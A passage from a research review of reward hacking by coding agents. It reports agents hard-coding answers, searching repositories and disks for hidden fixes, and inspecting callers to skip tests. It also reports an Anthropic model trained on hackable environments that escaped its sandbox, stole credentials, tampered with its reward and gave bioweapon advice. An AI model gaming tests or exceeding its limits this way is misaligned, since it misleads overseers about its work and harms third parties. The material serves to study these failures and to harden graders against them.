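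Held-out tests flagged four honest submissions, which were too slow or had missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test. Claude's three heuristic solutions passed because the original test suite covered too little, and a random sample of those tests has the same gaps.

GPT-5 was the better detector here, with no known misses on problems with sound tests, but there were only 12 hacks to find, in short programs. In ImpossibleBench, model judges caught 86–89% of hacks on contest problems but only 42–65% on repository tasks. One judge accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that it had preserved "backward compatibility", when it had kept the outdated behaviour that the task asked it to fix.

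The most useful result for test authors is that the agents hard-coded answers more often when the tests were faulty. Nine problems had faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several valid outputs, while others broke the rules in the problem's own description. OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hard-coded answers on four of these problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On the 145 sound problems, people confirmed hacks in 0.7% of submissions by Codex, 2.1% by Claude Code and 0.7% by Gemini CLI.

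Nine problems is a small sample, but the results fit Anthropic's observation about conflicting requirements. A better-written test can therefore prevent hacks that it couldn't detect, because an agent is less likely to cheat when it can pass by solving the task. This may be the clearest way a test suite's author influences gaming. However, the models had already been trained, and nobody measured whether training on sound tests would have reduced hacking.

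The researchers later tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They found no overall trend in hacking over time, though it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. Those models also solved more of the problems, so they may just have had less need to hack, and they could still hack on harder tasks.

### Looking for an answer that isn't there

Gui's study, from November 2026, counts attempts and makes success impossible in a different way. The tests are sound, but the environment contains no copy of the fix. Gui removed later versions from the repository's history, deleted leftover snapshots from Git's storage and blocked the network. The models could read files but not change them, and had to plan fixes for 20 issues in three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). Each model had three runs per issue.

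Gui sorts the attempts by how far they go beyond an engineer's normal work. At the lowest level, a model looks for later versions of the project through ordinary version control or tries to download them. At the next, it searches Git's raw storage for snapshots that no label points to. At the highest, it leaves the repository and searches the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests. Gui doesn't count browsing the project's history with a routine command or reproducing a fix memorized in training.

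Nearly all of the eight main models, which came from Chinese developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, tried to find the answer. Only two issues drew no attempts, and both look trivial (correcting an email address and adding a file type). In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy the whole repository, so the fix might still be there. It searched the history, the storage, the network and the disk before giving up. A GLM model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out the fix itself, so a lack of ability wasn't the reason it had tried to hack the task.

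Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, was flagged only for looking through installed packages while repairing a build system, which Gui considers normal engineering. Some of the other models' flags may be equally innocent, since a programmer might list installed libraries for many reasons. The study didn't include OpenAI's models because they were incompatible with its software.

Gui attributes this shortcut to training environments that did leak the answer. That is plausible, and would mean that excellent tests in one environment don't prevent a shortcut learned in another. But Gui trained no models, so the study can't confirm where the shortcut came from.

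### Why the rates disagree

The rates from these studies can't go into one ranking. GPT-5 alone produced all of the following figures:

| Study and tasks | What counted as a hack | Rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, repository tasks, one value changed | Any pass | 76% |
| ImpossibleBench, repository tasks, contradictory tests | Any pass | 54% |
| ImpossibleBench, contest problems, one value changed | Any pass | 2.9% |
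| EvilGenie, problems with faulty tests | Stored answers or altered tests, confirmed by a person | 44% (4 of 9) |
| EvilGenie, sound problems | The same | 0.7% |
| METR, HCAST and RE-Bench | Runs that METR judged to be hacks | 2.3% |

Much of this variation comes from whether the task can be solved. A model as strong as GPT-5 can usually solve a sound contest problem, but on an impossible task it can only hack, fail or object.

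The reported rate of hacking also depends on what counts as a hack. In EvilGenie, a judge flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as strict hacks, but 25.3% when heuristic solutions also counted. The choice of denominator matters too. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, in which 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's *successful* runs on one benchmark had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving it. The same model made almost no suspicious searches in Gui's study, but both results could be accurate, because Gui had removed the answer, counted searches instead of successes, and excluded routine browsing of the history.

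Newer benchmarks add more definitions of cheating. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural-looking shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found that they took shortcuts at rates between 0% and 13.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cheating on cybersecurity tasks, which it defines as any action that is forbidden or out of scope. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's rates as 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's rate was much higher, at 37.5%, on Anthropic's impossible coding problems. AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, often without mentioning it in the written reasoning.

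The latest figures come from a public benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched on December 1, 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model, with a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. At the other extreme, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's announcement (2026) puts the lowest rates between 0.7% and 9.5%, for a slightly different list of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

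The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% on this benchmark is large enough to show that some developers have greatly reduced hacking in these scenarios, while others have not. But 25 scenarios can't represent every situation an agent will meet, and a score of 0.8% here doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra hacks less than GPT-5 did on METR's tasks. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI companies, though it says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

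Even at a low rate, hacking becomes likely over many opportunities. If an agent had 100 independent opportunities to hack and a 0.8% chance of taking each one, it would have a 55% chance of hacking at least once. At 4.1% per opportunity, it would almost certainly hack at least once.

A low rate of hacking is even less reassuring during training. If one hack passes the tests in a group where every genuine attempt fails, GRPO gives it a large advantage, so the policy will probably hack more often afterward.

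### What rewarded hacking does to a model

Thaman found that reinforcement learning was associated with more hacking, partly by comparing two closely related models. Rogero describes another experiment, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research examined what o3 does when it believes that satisfying the user and satisfying the grader require different things. The model favoured the grader more as its training progressed.

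The effects can extend beyond code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported, according to Rogero, that a model which learned to hack its training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed didn't stop the hacking, but it reduced the other misbehaviour more effectively, apparently because hacking was then no longer disobedience.

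Anthropic followed this up on a larger scale in August 2026. Its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew to be hackable, all taken from the company's real training. They thought this was plausibly what ordinary training might produce without serious efforts to prevent hacking. The model, which they called Hacker-Opus, learned to hack the environments and then behaved far worse in other graded tasks.

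In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it did this even though it had described the target as real and its instructions put outside systems off limits. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making biological weapons when a grader rewarded this. In its written reasoning in these cases, it focused on satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

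Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving earned nothing. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond its task. It had apparently learned to pursue whatever the current grader rewarded. An ordinary safety test with no visible score may therefore miss the problem.

The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized attack in these simulations. Anthropic tentatively concludes that rewarded hacking is a plausible contributor to real incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison with the starting checkpoint supports this, but it can't fully separate the effect of hacking from the effect of so much additional training. A better control would be a model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. In a separate review of its own models' cybersecurity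 incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

Hacking doesn't always spread this widely. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that exploits carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". Models that learned from another model's answers also picked up its exploits. In several cases, exploits were more persistent when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning. Some policies kept or improved their ordinary benchmark scores while using exploits, so a developer comparing test suites by benchmark score alone could easily choose the one that led the policy to cheat.

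## Who wrote the tests, and how much wrong code they accept

A policy can also earn reward for wrong code without exploiting the tests, because the tests miss some ordinary mistakes. If experts' tests missed fewer, that would be a good reason to pay experts to write them. Researchers have measured how much wrong code passes tests written by crowd workers, software maintainers and language models. But these test suites also differ in size and purpose, so it is hard to isolate the effect of who wrote them.

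### Three tests from crowd workers, a hundred from a program

In July 2026, Zhang published a preregistered experiment that trained the same model on the same tasks with two different test suites. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises written by crowd workers. Austin, Odena and colleagues later checked and edited 426 of its 974 problems by hand, partly to make sure the tests matched the descriptions (*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, 2021). Experts did not write the tests, although the RobustTests paper, by a different Zhang and colleagues at Ant Group, lists MBPP among benchmarks with expert-curated tests.

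The second suite, MBPP+, uses EvalPlus, a method introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023). ChatGPT reads the reference solution and some existing tests, then proposes inputs that might expose mistakes. A program makes many small changes to these inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. For the median task, ChatGPT might propose [9, 1, 5], and the program might change it to [9, 2, 5] or [9, 1, 5, 5]. A check for valid inputs would discard [9, 1, 5, 5], because the task allows only lists of odd length.

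MBPP has an average of 3.1 original tests per task, and MBPP+ adds an average of 105.4 generated tests. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of the tasks, using only the original tests as the reward in five runs and only the generated tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps, and all other settings were the same. Zhang then tested all ten trained models on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, using generated tests to score them.

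The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points but lowered performance on the unfamiliar tasks by only 0.20 points (90% interval: −0.42 to 0.74). Before training, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest loss that would count as harmless. The average loss also stayed within this margin in repeat experiments with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, although the Llama results were too noisy to establish this for the MBPP tasks alone.

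However, the policies had little improvement to lose, because training raised their scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the unfamiliar MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. A true gap at the upper end of the interval would be about a third of that improvement.

### What the extra reward paid for

About 15% of the answers that passed the original tests failed the generated ones. Some of these answers were correct, because the generated tests have faults too. Zhang audited all 2,821 such answers from the Qwen runs and found that 1,342 of them (47.57%) were wrong. The uncertainty is large (36% to 61%) because a few tasks account for many of the cases. The estimate also fell during the audit, from 68.84% to 59.91% to 47.57%, as Zhang found more reasons not to count an answer as wrong.

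One excused group came from a task to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution overwrites the stored length with each new run instead of keeping the longest. As a result, 48 of the task's 102 generated tests require a wrong answer, such as 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa". For another task, the generated tests pass decimal numbers to a function meant only for whole numbers. A third task is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance, and one test requires a particular answer for an empty string, a case the description doesn't mention.

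Truly wrong programs therefore made up about 7% of the rewarded answers and roughly half of the 8.37-point inflation. The rest came mostly from faults in the generated tests and from correct but slow programs. The share of truly wrong code was 45.37% in the DeepSeek runs and 62.78% in the Llama runs, which Zhang audited less thoroughly.

The tasks prone to false positives were also easy to identify before training. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model. On 77 of the 250 tasks, at least one answer passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded answers on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, so a developer with little expert time would know which tests to repair first.

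### Mistakes the models already made

If the policies had learned to exploit the original tests, the share of false positives among rewarded answers should have grown. In the Qwen runs it was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. Zhang then trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly convincing, but a rise of four percentage points in the Llama runs would probably have gone undetected.

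The wrong programs didn't look like a spreading trick, either. All 55 truly wrong programs in the largest persistent group were different from one another, and a search of all the false positives found no signs of deliberate hacking. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. Of the 11 persistent errors Zhang examined, 9 were, by the main way of counting, at least as common among accepted answers before training as after it.

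Zhang concludes that the original tests selected errors the models already made, and that training did not teach the models to exploit the tests. This is partly because GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage, so an update favours wrong programs alone only if every passing program is wrong. This happened in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program.

Those groups should have made the errors more common, but the policy had few chances to learn from them. Zhang's counts imply that each step used about 16 answers from two tasks, so a 400-step run visited each of the 250 tasks only about three times. A mistake that earns reward on a single task can hardly become more common in three visits. In the planted-error experiments by Egashira and colleagues, small models did learn to exploit a checker, but the same trick worked on every question.

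The size of the models also limits the conclusion. A model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters makes many unintentional mistakes on short exercises and is unlikely to work out what a hidden test checks. A much larger model would make fewer of these mistakes, so it would get less reward by accident, but it would be better at finding loopholes on purpose. It might also be able to read files and run commands in a software project. Zhang's result therefore suggests that weak tests can be fairly harmless when a model isn't capable enough to exploit them, but it doesn't show that they would be harmless for the models companies now train.

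### Attacking maintainers' tests

Maintainers know their software far better than MBPP's crowd workers needed to know Python. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how much wrong code maintainers' tests accept when a model tries to exploit them. The November 2026 version covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from the Python projects Astropy, an astronomy library, and Django, a web framework.

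For each task, a language model acting as the attacker saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and up to the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It then wrote up to three patches designed to pass the tests without fixing the problem. Rajan ran the patches and compared each passing patch with the gold patch. If the code differed, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that ran both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch.

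| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The tests were the same in every row, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as on the tests. A report that 22.4% of tasks are hackable is hard to interpret unless it identifies the attacker and what the attacker could see. The number of attempts also matters, since each run with Sonnet 5.5 broke 28 or 29 tasks, but the three runs together broke 35 of the 49. Comparing expert-written tests with model-written ones would require giving the same attacker the same information and number of attempts on both suites.

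Some attacks were blatant. One Astropy patch checked which functions had called it and skipped the fix for two particular tests. A Django patch set security options only for the file names used in the test. But a patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct, since many issues have more than one valid solution. The last column is stricter, counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes. Based on a person's reading of Sonnet 4's passing patches, 16.3% of the tasks were hackable.

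Comparing passing patches with the gold patch (the official fix) also keeps correct solutions from being counted as exploits. On three of the 14 tasks where Sonnet 4's patches passed, every passing patch was the official fix or equivalent to it. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the official fix. For a small bug, the shortest code that passes the tests is often the correct solution, though the model may also have memorized some of the fixes.

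These rates measure what the tests allow, not what a policy would do in training, because Rajan told the attacker to cheat and showed it the tests. Rajan also looked at 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. Their pass rate was 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap seems to arise because the hackable tasks are easier to pass by any means. A modest difference remained after accounting for this, so weak tests may have helped the submitted models a little.

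### Wrong fixes among rewarded runs

Rajan also looked for wrong code in runs where models had not been told to cheat. SWE-smith released 5,016 runs used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B by imitation. Each had been kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan took one run per task from 12 projects, left out patches identical to the gold patch, and got usable results for 873 patches.

Of these, 530 behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one input, and 169 did so on a case described in the issue. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed them independently, and no person labelled the cases. The share was 6.4% counting only patches that both models judged wrong, and 10.5% counting patches that either model judged wrong.

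Some of the wrong fixes handled only the specific cases in the tests. One checked for the exact path that appears in the test, and another detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Others look more like incomplete work, such as a component that should load 589 modules but loads only 400. The 6.9% includes both kinds, so it doesn't measure gaming alone.

Similar audits found wrong fixes in 5.4% of 485 runs from R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 runs from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. On the DeepSWE benchmark, models judged 12 (0.9%) of the leading models' 1,344 passing patches to be wrong, although a deliberate attack had broken 9 of the benchmark's 112 tasks. Rajan selected the samples in different ways and later used stricter reviews, so we can't tell from these percentages whose tests are better.

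In ordinary runs, a few percent of passing patches were wrong, while deliberate attacks succeeded on up to 58% of tasks. A policy probably starts training closer to the ordinary runs, but because reinforcement learning rewards any patch that passes, training could move it towards behaving like the attacks.

### Generated tests for programming contests

Contest problems make it easier to measure a test suite's errors, because the contest's own tests provide a verdict on each program. HardTests (He et al.) used these verdicts to evaluate its set of model-generated tests and two older sets, TACO and CodeContests. A language model wrote TACO's test inputs directly, while CodeContests added altered versions of existing inputs.

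The researchers collected programs from language models for 1,253 problems and from people for 800 problems. They measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that the tests accept. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Test set | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o | Programs by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0%, 79.0% | 87.8%, 75.4% | 81.5%, 80.8% |
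| CodeContests | 51.6%, 86.0% | 84.7%, 89.0% | 77.9%, 86.3% |
| HardTests | 79.2%, 91.7% | 93.2%, 96.5% | 79.1%, 93.0% |

HardTests had the best recall throughout and the best precision on programs written by models, but TACO was slightly more precise on programs written by people. He et al. think this is because HardTests is particularly good at catching slow programs. Among the wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by models were too slow, compared with 14.9% of those written by people.

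Precision also depends on which model wrote the programs. A weaker model submits more wrong programs, so a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. On the hardest problems, 55.9% of the Qwen programs that passed HardTests were correct, compared with 17.8% of those that passed TACO's tests. A policy of that ability trained with TACO's tests would therefore have earned most of its reward on those problems for wrong code.

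He and colleagues also added the parts of HardTests one at a time. Precision on the Qwen programs was 42.4% with only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly. Adding inputs from generator programs raised it to 64.7%, and adding inputs targeted at particular flawed approaches raised it to 79.2%. Recall hardly changed. On programs by GPT-4o and by people, the targeted inputs added only about two points of precision, perhaps because those programs contained fewer of the obvious flaws that GPT-4o had imagined.

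Better tests seemed to help in training too. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with each set of tests, and evaluated it on 105 others:

| Training tests | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The two trained policies differ by less than three problems for one attempt and eight for ten attempts. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps and didn't measure gaming.

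Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit when they rebuilt the HardTests method and trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The model scored 65.25 on LiveCodeBench when trained with those tests and 65.75 with tests that a model wrote directly. With their own method, RobustTests, it scored 67.84. RobustTests starts with faulty programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests, has a model write new tests to break them, and then selects tests that catch different faults. Skipping the selection step lowered the score by about one point, which could easily be chance.

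These studies can't show whether generated tests are better than those of the contest's problem setters, because they used the setters' tests to decide which programs were correct. But He et al. report that 46% of the programs that passed the CodeContests tests had the right logic but were too slow to pass the human-written tests. The problem setters had anticipated this kind of failure, which the generated tests often missed.

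### Correct code that the tests reject

Audits by OpenAI mainly found the opposite error, tests that reject correct code. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers per task. The developers rated whether each description was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). They flagged the tests in 61.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 tasks that passed the review.

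The developers had no separate rating for tests that accept wrong solutions and could mention the problem only in a free-text field. Their review was therefore much better suited to removing strict tests than weak ones. This may partly explain why Rajan could break so many tasks in a set that experts had already checked.

Even so, many strict tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features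 the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports similar problems in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Weak tests affected a much smaller share of the benchmark, 4.1% by the agents' review and 9.4% by the engineers'.

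Neither audit shows that weak tests are rare. A test that accepts wrong code helps models pass, so a sample of tasks that models fail will contain few such tests. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro also relied partly on records of failed attempts. Comparing the engineers with the agents tells us more about expertise, because both reviewed the same tasks. The engineers flagged tests as weak more than twice as often, so they may have been better at noticing missing checks. They were also more willing to call tasks broken in general, which could explain some of the difference.

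Strict tests can also encourage gaming. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling from Django's release notes that a later version had added the parameter. In training, this test would reward remembering the official change and reject an honest solution that used another name. Gabor and colleagues also found that coding agents hard-coded answers more often when the tests were faulty.

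### Expertise, number and purpose

Experts might write better tests because they know the subject, because they write more tests, or because someone has asked them to catch wrong programs. Most of the comparisons change at least two of these at once:

| Comparison | Who wrote the tests | Tests per task | Aimed at wrong programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP and MBPP+ | Crowd workers; ChatGPT and a program | 3.1; 105.4 | No; partly |
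| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | Researchers; ChatGPT and a program | 9.6; 764.1 | No; partly |
| Full and reduced HumanEval+ | The same authors | 764.1; 16.1 | Partly; selected for catching faults |
| HardTests without and with aimed inputs | GPT-4o in both cases | Fewer; more | No; yes |

The two versions of HumanEval+ show that the choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues first expanded the benchmark from 9.6 tests per task to 764.1, which lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 76.2%. They then cut the set to about 16 tests per task that still covered the same branches of the code and caught the same planted bugs and the same wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the smaller set, so about seven well-chosen extra tests per task caused 85% of the drop caused by more than 750.

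The best way to choose tests was to see which ones caught real mistakes. GPT-4 scored 86.0% when Liu and colleagues selected tests only to cover the same branches of code, but 78.7% when they selected tests that caught other models' wrong programs. An expert who has seen a few wrong programs might therefore write a better suite than one who has only the problem description. But Liu and colleagues chose from hundreds of generated tests, and a person writing 16 from scratch might not find the same ones.

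The purpose of the tests also seems to matter. In the HardTests experiment, precision rose from 64.7% to 79.2% when the same author added inputs aimed at flawed approaches. This also increased the number of tests, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of purpose from that of number.

None of these comparisons varies only the test writers' expertise. Experts do make mistakes. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December because of missing brackets. Maintainers, unlike contest setters, don't write tests to defeat clever wrong answers, so their tests may miss wrong code more because of what the tests were for than because of what the maintainers knew. This is a guess, because fixing a bug in a large project is very different from solving a contest problem.

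In a fairer comparison, maintainers, other programmers and a language model would write the same number of tests for the same issues. Half of each group would see examples of wrong patches first. The same attacker would then try to get wrong code past every suite, and running a varied set of valid solutions would show which suites were too strict. Training a capable policy on each suite, with many visits to every task, would show whether the differences between suites affect how much the policy games them.

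## Repairing tests and protecting the grader

A developer with thousands of tasks will usually want to repair the existing tests rather than write new ones. Both engineers and language models have done this, sometimes with one model trying to exploit the tests and another fixing the weaknesses it finds, in a loop. Other protections leave the tests unchanged and prevent the policy from accessing the grader or the answer.

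### What engineers changed in SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, a few months after OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026). Of the 731 original tasks, they repaired 391 and discarded 89. In the last round of audits, models flagged 200 tasks, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours checking those flags, about two hours per task.

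Most repairs changed the instructions or the grading software and left the tests as they were:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
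| Other | 15 | 6 |

In one task, a hidden test expected a program to report an application as "Sample", but the instruction led models to report "Sample.app". The team added the missing rule to the instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept an edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

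This blind check is good at finding tests that reject correct work, but it can't find tests that accept wrong work, because the second engineer is trying to do the task properly. The team discarded 33 of the 34 tasks whose tests checked too little and added a single assertion to the other, rather than writing new tests. In one discarded task, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

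Many weak tests seem to have escaped notice. Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which tried each task once without seeing the tests and once with access to them. It got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 tasks. One patch answered the tested queries from a 16-entry table, and another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments in the tests. On 35 more tasks, a patch passed but Rajan couldn't determine whether it was correct, so the true number could be much higher.

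Neither Rajan nor the maintainers report running this attack on the original tasks, so it isn't clear how much the repair reduced the number of hackable tasks. Rajan's earlier rates for SWE-bench Verified can't serve as a baseline, because the tasks were different and the attacker saw different information.

Human review also left faulty graders in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review. Rajan later found four wrong solutions that had passed in public leaderboard runs on the previous version, and version 2.1 had not fixed the graders that accepted them.

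### Running a test on the right patch and the wrong one

Models can write the missing tests, but many of the tests they write are faulty. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits in SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on the official fixes (gold patches). Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. The causes included wrong import paths and an assertion that reversed a function's documented behaviour.

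A judge model then read the tests and decided which exploits each one would block. Across four versions of the procedure, Rajan could run the code to check 61 of the judge's claims that a test blocked an exploit, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the gold patch, and in 16 it passed on both the gold patch and the exploit, so it did not block the exploit. In the version that did not first run the tests on the gold patch, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but only one was.

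Running each new test on both patches avoids these mistakes. Suppose a model proposes three tests to catch the median program that forgets to sort its list:

| Proposed test | Correct program | Program that doesn't sort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [9, 1, 5] should give 5 | Passes | Fails | Keep the test |
| [3, 5, 8] should give 5 | Passes | Passes | The test blocks nothing |
| [9, 1, 5] should give 1 | Fails | Passes | The test is wrong |

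With this check, Rajan's later pipeline produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes it had identified in the SWE-smith training runs. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. The pipeline also produced a working test for each of the 23 hacked tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. It used models to identify the wrong fixes, so some of the 324 may be correct code that a new test now rejects.

A test that passes the check rejects one known wrong patch, but it can still miss a different wrong patch or reject a correct solution that differs from the gold patch. On DeepSWE, Rajan wrote tests for the 12 patches that models had judged wrong and ran the tests on all 437 passing patches for the same eight tasks. They rejected those 12 and 19 others. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so they may contain the same mistakes, or the new tests may be too strict.

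### The attack-and-repair loop

The remedy for overly strict repairs is to try honest solutions as well as wrong ones. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) built this into the method they describe in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. Their loop uses three model agents, each with its own job:

1. The hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts per round and can learn from its failures. If all three fail, the loop stops.
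2. The fixer reads the successful attack and changes the grader to reject it. It can also report that the supposed attack was an honest solution.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the new grader. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the loop undoes the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The hacker then attacks the repaired version. Repeating the attack matters because a task can have several weaknesses, and blocking one would leave the others. On a task about setting up a virtual display, models passed by installing fake packages, running a fake process, or replacing the program that reports the screen's resolution.

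To measure how common such weaknesses are, the researchers told three models to hack 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without showing them the graders. The models hacked 323 tasks, or 16%. That figure is rough, because some of the same researchers later reported 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%, based on the same number of hacked runs. The later count included twice as many hackable tasks from Terminal-Bench and its variants.

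The loop's hacker can read the grader's code, although a policy in training normally can't. This access lets a weaker model find faults that a stronger one might otherwise discover by trial and error. Fixers working on different tasks can also share repairs if the tasks use the same grading software.

Gemini 3 Flash ran the loop on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to hack them. The loop reduced the attacker's success rate from 39% to 17%. When the researchers gave the attacker descriptions of published hacks, the rate fell less, from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task about repairing a statistical model, the fixer had added a check on the model's gradients that rejected fake results but also some reasonable solutions.

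Without a proper solver, a repaired grader can reject honest solutions, as happened in an experiment on KernelBench, a set of tasks about speeding up programs for graphics processors. To save money, Zhong and colleagues tested each repair only on the reference solution. Attacks based on published hacks had succeeded 62% of the time before the repairs, and the repaired grader blocked them all. But it also rejected every honest solution, because the fixer had disabled a standard function for loading custom code. The reference solution didn't use that function, so testing on it hadn't revealed the problem. After the researchers showed the fixer these failures, it relaxed the grader. Gemini's honest attempts then passed 98% of the time, and the attacks still all failed.

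### Preparing for a stronger attacker

In October 2026, an overlapping team published an improved version in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It first separates the grader from the policy. Software runs the reference solution in a disposable container and lists what the grader needs, based on the files the solution changes. From then on, the grader runs in a fresh container that receives only the listed items. The list is deliberately broad at first and usually includes the whole working directory, but the fixer can later shorten or extend it.

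Each repair must then pass three checks. First, a model checks that the change doesn't weaken or remove a real requirement. Second, the new grader must accept every honest solution collected so far. Third, a solver that has seen neither the grader nor those solutions must complete the task. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the new solver used an extra file that the grader's container didn't receive. The loop rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file to the list of those the container receives.

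GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, ran up to 15 rounds of this loop on each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5 then attempted the tasks honestly and attacked them in three ways:

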